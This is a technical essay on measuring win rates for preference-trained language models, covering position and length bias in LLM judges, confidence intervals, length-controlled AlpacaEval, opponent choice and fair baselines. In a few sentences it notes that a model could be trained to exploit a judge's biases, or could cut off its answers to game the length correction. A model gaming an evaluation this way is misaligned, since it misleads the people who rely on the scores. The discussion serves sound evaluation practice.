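The order in which a judge sees the responses also affects the win rate. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 15% of pairs regardless of quality and judges the other pairs correctly. A policy with a true win rate of 70% would score 74.5% if its responses always came first and 59.5% if they always came second. Shuffling the order gives 67% on average, which removes the advantage of position but still pulls the result towards 50%. Judging every pair in both orders gives the same average with less noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaged the judge's probabilities over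 both orders instead. For stronger judges, they report 17% to 44% less position bias than with a random order.

### How uncertain a win rate is

If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of the win rate is

SE = √(Σ (s_i − Ŵ)² / (n(n − 1)))

Without ties this is almost exactly √(Ŵ(1 − Ŵ)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

On TL;DR, DRPO won 57.5% of comparisons with ORPO, a method that combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss and needs no reference policy. Xu and colleagues probably used 200 prompts, because their seven win rates against variants of DPO are all multiples of half a percentage point, including 63.5%, or 127 out of 200. If so, DRPO won 115 comparisons with ORPO and lost 85. The standard error would be 3.5 points, and the 95% interval would be about 51% to 64%. DRPO is probably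 better than ORPO on this task, but the data are consistent with either a negligible or a large lead.

Running more comparisons makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance. If DRPO were exactly as good as each of the seven methods it was compared with, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold about 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below about 0.7%. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. For DRPO's 115 wins out of 200 against ORPO, it is about 4%, so that lead fails the corrected test, while the other six pass. Holm's correction limits the same risk with less strict thresholds. It tests the strongest result first and relaxes the threshold after each pass. The lead over ORPO is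 the weakest of the seven, so it is tested last, at 5%, and just passes.

Many studies compare two methods through their win rates against a common opponent. Since both methods answer the same prompts, a paired test is more precise than treating the two win rates as independent. The test takes the difference between the two methods' scores on each prompt, then computes the average difference and its standard error. Suppose two methods win 60% and 56% of 805 comparisons with the same opponent. The difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of 4.8 points if the win rates are treated as independent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, because some prompts are hard for both methods, the paired test reduces the margin to 3.4 points and the difference becomes significant.

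Repeated measurements on the same prompts don't count as new prompts. Testing 200 prompts at five temperatures produces 1,000 verdicts, but the five verdicts on one prompt tend to agree, so analysts should average each prompt's verdicts before computing the standard error.

These intervals also don't account for how much results would vary if researchers trained the policy again. For Dr. GRPO with Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues report an average win rate of 21.0% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Each seed had its own supervised model, preference data and proxy reward model. With 512 evaluation prompts, random variation in the verdicts alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so most of the spread came from training. A test with one run per method can establish that one checkpoint beats another, but it's weak evidence that its method is better.

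### People, language models and reward models as judges

Human judgments are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, but they are expensive and noisy. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target rather than the truth.

LLM judges are much cheaper than human raters. The best-known figure for their accuracy comes from the 2023 benchmark MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that this is comparable to how often people agreed with each other, but that it doesn't establish reliability in every domain.

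If a judge agrees with people with probability a, and its mistakes don't depend on which policy wrote the better response, a true win rate W becomes

W_observed = ½ + (2a − 1)(W − ½)

With a judge accuracy of a = 0.8, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%. Detecting this smaller lead takes almost three times as many prompts, but the better policy still has the higher win rate. The ranking can only reverse if the judge's mistakes favour one of the policies.

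An overall agreement rate may also be too optimistic for this purpose. Robust methods usually start from the same base model and data, so their responses can be hard to tell apart. Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often a judge's preferences among three models' responses to the same instruction were inconsistent, for instance preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, however similar the models were.

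A gold reward model is the cheapest judge and gives researchers the most control, because they know exactly how it scores responses. But a policy that does well in such a test has learned to produce responses that one particular model scores highly, and people may prefer different ones.

Ono and colleagues checked this by giving the same TL;DR policies to other judges. Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had labelled the preference data. Gemma 3 27B came from a different model family than the policies and the reward models. The table shows win rates in percent against human-written summaries:

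| Method | Skywork | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with the variance rule | 6.1 | not tested | 3.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | not tested | 21.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | not tested | 25.1 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 78.5 | 43.7 |

The methods rank in the same order under every judge, so SignCert-PO is unlikely to have won only by producing summaries that Skywork in particular scores highly. But the win rates vary widely between judges. GPT-4.1 Nano rates SignCert-PO's summaries clearly better than the human-written ones, while Gemma rates them worse. AdvPO's lead over BSPO also falls from 6.6 points to 3.2 under Gemma, and a 3.2-point gap is within the variation between seeds.

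### Biases that favour one policy

Judges' random mistakes only pull a win rate towards 50%, and order bias does the same once researchers shuffle or swap the responses. Bias towards longer answers, a certain style or a certain model family is more serious, because it favours the same response in either position.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures such biases with pairs that should tie. For length, one response is an expanded version of the other. The bias score is

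b = P(judge picks the longer response) − P(judge picks the shorter one)

If a judge picks the longer response in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10 and calls 10 ties, its score for length preference is (30 − 10) / 50, or 0.4. The order of the responses can distort this kind of test. The longer response came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so the researchers scored each verdict by the length of the chosen response rather than its position. Similar pairs test whether a judge prefers markdown formatting to plain text.

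Recent papers mostly cite ranges for judge bias from earlier studies. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists 5% to 15% for order bias, 10% to 20% for length bias and 10% to 25% for preference for the judge's own model family. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says order bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points. These figures come from different judges and definitions, so they are only a rough guide, but they are as large as many of the leads that papers on robust methods report.

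*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts judge biases into twelve types and measures each one only on pairs that the judge first got right. A changed verdict then means the bias turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. Without this restriction, a judge could look biased simply because it was inaccurate.

A judge's preference for its own answers is particularly hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, those answers may really be better. Tasks with checkable answers help separate bias from a real difference in quality, since a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one is clearly biased. The bias can also extend to related models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes "preference leakage" towards particular model families, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) varies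 the judge's family in its experiment.

When two policies come from the same base model, a judge's preference for that model's family should affect both about equally. The more likely problem is that one training method moves the policy's style closer to the judge's. Teaching a small model to write long, confident, neatly formatted answers may raise its win rate more with a GPT-4 judge than with people. Developers can also deliberately train a model to produce whatever an automatic judge overrates.

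### How AlpacaEval controls for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

Here m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the instruction. θ_m − θ_b measures the general gap in quality. Δ is the length of m's response minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length matters. The tanh makes extra length count for less and less. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, with γ_x estimated jointly from all the models on the leaderboard.

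To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions. Suppose a model has a quality gap of 0.5 over the baseline, φ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation shorter. The length term is then −0.76. If we ignore the difficulty term, the raw log-odds are 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26, so the model wins 44% of the time. Setting the length term to zero raises its win rate to 62%.

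To test the correction, they asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt. The table shows win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
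| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, and correcting for length reduced the change to 10 points. The correction removed almost all of the change for Mixtral but left a 12-point range for Claude 2.1. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it asked for.

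In Xu and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, length control raised ORPO's win rate against the supervised model from 53.9% to 75.9%. The raw rate was the lowest of the eight methods they tested there. DRPO's win rate rose only from 84.8% to 86.4%, so its lead over ORPO fell from 31 points to about 10. Length control changed the other methods' win rates by less than three points. ORPO's answers were probably much shorter, which would explain most of its apparent weakness.

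The corrected figure isn't necessarily right. Some short answers lose because they leave out something the user needs, and the regression can't distinguish this from a judge's bias toward long text, so it may remove part of a real difference in quality. A model could exploit this by cutting off its answers to questions it does badly on. Its losses would then coincide with short answers, and the correction would attribute them to length. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes such losses to the model first. Reporting both win rates with average answer lengths lets readers see how much the correction matters.

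Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models of very different quality. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous models' answers. This correlation supports using AlpacaEval to rank models on a leaderboard, but two fine-tuned versions of the same small model are much harder to tell apart.

### Why the opponent matters

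VRPO's win rates on HH range from 53% to 98% depending on the opponent, so no single win rate describes how good it is. Weak opponents make good policies hard to tell apart. Under Bradley-Terry, improving a policy's reward by half a point raises its win rate from 50% to 62% against an opponent that started with equal reward, but only from 95% to 97% against one whose reward was three points lower. The standard error is smaller near 100%, but not by enough to make up for the smaller difference. An opponent that is far too strong causes the same problem near 0%, as GPT-4 Turbo did for Xu and colleagues' small models.

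A weak opponent can reverse a ranking. Suppose policy A earns rewards of 4 and 0 on two equally common kinds of prompt, while policy B earns 1 on both. One opponent always earns −2 and another always earns 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats the stronger opponent more often than B does (39% versus 12%), but B beats the weaker one slightly more often than A does (95% versus 94%).

| Policy | Against the weak opponent | Against the strong opponent | Against the other policy |
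|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.9% | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| B | 95.3% | 11.9% | 38.9% |

Policy B looks slightly better against the weak opponent because A's large advantage on the first kind of prompt adds few wins against that opponent. A does better against the strong opponent and in the direct comparison. The example has no cyclic preferences, and Bradley-Terry holds exactly for each prompt.

The judge's inconsistency adds to the problem. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found that the ranking depended on which model served as the baseline. They found no cycles between models (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) when they averaged over both orders of showing the judge the two responses, though a few appeared when they called the judge once with the responses in random order. Rankings can change even without a cycle. If A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in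 70% and B beats C in 72%, then A ranks above B when B is the baseline but below B when C is.

Their remedy is to compare every pair of models and fit a Bradley-Terry score to all the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Comparing 20 models this way takes 190 pairings instead of 19, so they also propose a tournament with fewer pairings, which matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. A paper with five or six methods could easily compare every pair, as Xu and colleagues do for DPO, PPO and the two versions of DRPO.

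### Comparing methods fairly

Researchers usually give their own new method more attention than they give the baselines. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO but ran DPO and most of its variants with default settings. On TL;DR, DRPO beat IPO in 98.5% of comparisons. IPO had done reasonably well on HH, winning 79% of comparisons with the supervised model on AlpacaEval, so the TL;DR result probably reflects a failed IPO run more than DRPO's strength. In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of trial runs to tune settings such as the KL weight, learning rate and length of training.

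The choice of checkpoint can affect win rates as much as the settings do. In Ono and colleagues' experiment with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO led Dr. GRPO by 39 points at the end of training. At their best checkpoints, SignCert-PO reached 62.1%, Dr. GRPO 55.8% and DPO 52.3%, which reduces SignCert-PO's lead over Dr. GRPO to about six points. Most of the 39-point lead therefore arose because SignCert-PO could keep training without collapsing. This is useful when developers can't tell when to stop training, but those who can test checkpoints would gain much less.

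Choosing settings or checkpoints by win rate requires a set of prompts separate from those used for evaluation. Ono and colleagues instead chose every method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. With 512 prompts, win rates near 50% and independent errors, the best of six equally good settings would look about 2.8 points better than it is, and the best of three about 1.9 points better. SignCert-PO had six threshold settings and BSPO had three. This advantage is small compared with a lead of 39 points, but it matters for a lead of one or two.

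The policies being compared should also have moved a similar distance from the reference policy. Otherwise a method may win only because its policy was optimised further, or because training stopped before its reward model became unreliable. Plotting win rate against KL divergence shows both effects. A single comparison at the same β doesn't, because methods with an additional penalty move less. Even policies with equal KL divergence can have undergone different amounts of optimisation, as Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

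Sampling temperature can also favour one method. On TL;DR, DPO did better at lower temperatures and PPO did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because PPO had trained at temperature 1. Testing at several temperatures shows whether a method wins only at the one it was trained at. Prompts from another source, such as AlpacaEval for a model trained on HH, test whether the improvement extends beyond the training data.

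### The case for win rate as the target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify on their own. They require an evaluation's score to have two properties. First, when there is only one prompt and the policy and its opponent each always give the same response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response. Second, the score for a mixture of policies, prompts or opponents must be the weighted average of the scores for its parts. For example, if a policy behaves like π₁ in 30% of cases and like π₂ in the rest, its score must be 0.3 times the score of π₁ plus 0.7 times that of π₂.

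They prove that only scores of the following form have both properties:

score(π) = E[h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x))], with y from the policy and y₀ from the opponent

where h is any increasing function. The idea of the proof is simple. Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, and any set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts. The averaging rule reduces every case to single comparisons, and the first property fixes the score of each.

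With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs is not a measure of this kind, because it ignores how often the policy would produce the responses in those pairs. A policy can rank every pair correctly and still usually produce a bad response that isn't in any of them.

But the theorem doesn't determine which function h to use. If h is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the score is the policy's expected reward minus the opponent's. Expected reward therefore belongs to the same family as the win rate, although the two can rank policies differently, as in Munos and colleagues' example with three responses.

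The averaging rule can also be disputed. It excludes scores that give extra weight to the worst-served group of users or the worst 1% of prompts, which a developer might want if the system must be reliable. Zhang and Ranganath's result assumes that only average preference matters.

They also derive how far simple imitation can go. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a policy to imitate only the preferred response in each pair, and both responses in each pair came from the original policy. The resulting win rate over that policy is

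½ + 2 · E[Var(q(y))]

where q(y) is the chance that response y beats a random response from the original policy, and the variance is over that policy's responses to a prompt. In the example with 73% for A, q is 61.5% for A and 38.5% for B, so imitation wins 52.6% of comparisons. Always answering A would win 61.5%. A preference method that can't beat this simple baseline has little to recommend it.

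Training directly for win rate doesn't guarantee a high win rate in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and a second dialogue dataset. A judge model supplied both the labels and the final win rates. They tried three functions h, four KL weights, and both learned and exact preferences. On HH, ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model won 55% to 70% of comparisons with the starting model. With the judge's exact preferences, the same objective won only 42% to 55%, and it did worse at every KL weight. With h(p) = p, exact preferences did about as well as learned ones at three of the four weights.

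Across these runs, training loss predicted win rate better than any design choice. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that optimization difficulties had more effect than the objective. They recommend running reinforcement learning with several seeds and choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. Their results also make it harder to interpret wins by robust methods. If removing all the error from the preferences can make a policy worse, a new method may win mainly because it is easier to optimize, not because of how it handles reward error.

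### What win rates miss

A win rate counts every win equally, whether the better answer fixes a typo or prevents a serious injury. Replacing win-or-loss verdicts with preference probabilities helps only partly, because nearly everyone may prefer the better answer in both cases. One policy can therefore have a higher win rate than another and still do more harm.

Rare failures hardly affect a win rate. If a policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 200, its win rate falls by only half a point even if every dangerous answer turns a win into a loss. That is far below the 3.5-point standard error in the ORPO comparison. With 200 test prompts, there is also a 37% chance that no dangerous answer appears. Finding such failures requires tests with many more prompts that are likely to cause them.

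A win also doesn't mean the answer is good. One TL;DR post describes a group of students who spent two weeks looking for a boy with an unusual name. DPO's summary said the search took about four years, and DRPO's said the students terrified the boy for four weeks. The judge chose DRPO's summary as clearer and more concise, and mentioned neither mistake.

The most serious limitation of win rates for research on wrong reward models is that the judge and the reward model may share errors, just as two reward models trained on the same raters' labels can. The risk is greatest when both come from the same source. For example, GPT-4 produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2.0. A policy trained on UltraFeedback may score well on AlpacaEval 2.0 partly because it has learned to produce the kinds of responses GPT-4 models rate highly. Human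 raters who did not label the training data are a better check, even if they judge only a few hundred pairs.

### Varying the reward error

A single win rate with one reward model doesn't show that a method is robust, because the method might have won with a perfect reward model too. A convincing test would train each method on several reward models whose errors differ by known amounts, including one with no error. As the error grows, a robust method's results should get worse more slowly than those of other methods. The results with no error show whether the robust method has a lower win rate when the reward model is correct.

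Ono and colleagues did part of this by varying the amount of preference data for Pythia 1B. With one pair per prompt, SignCert-PO led Dr. GRPO by 39 points. With ten pairs, its best setting led by 23 points, and with twenty, Dr. GRPO led every SignCert-PO setting by at least 8 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the results for five or more pairs come from single runs and the reward model had begun to overfit at the largest amounts. They still suggest that SignCert-PO's benefit depends on the state of the reward model, which the comparison at one pair per prompt couldn't have shown alone.

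The kind of error matters as much as its size. Two reward models can both rank 75% of test pairs correctly even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other consistently overrates long answers. Training against scattered mistakes mostly slows improvement, while training against the length bias can make answers steadily worse. A fuller test would include five kinds of error: randomly flipped labels, a consistent bias, a reward model that can't represent some relevant feature, comparisons that cover few of the trained policy's responses, and a wrong reference policy. Testing each at three sizes, with five methods and three seeds, takes 225 training runs, which may be why most papers test only one or two kinds.

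Testing only one kind of error can also determine which method wins. Dr. DPO and KLDPO reweight comparisons in opposite directions, so an experiment with flipped labels favours Dr. DPO, and one in which the test users differ from the raters favours KLDPO.
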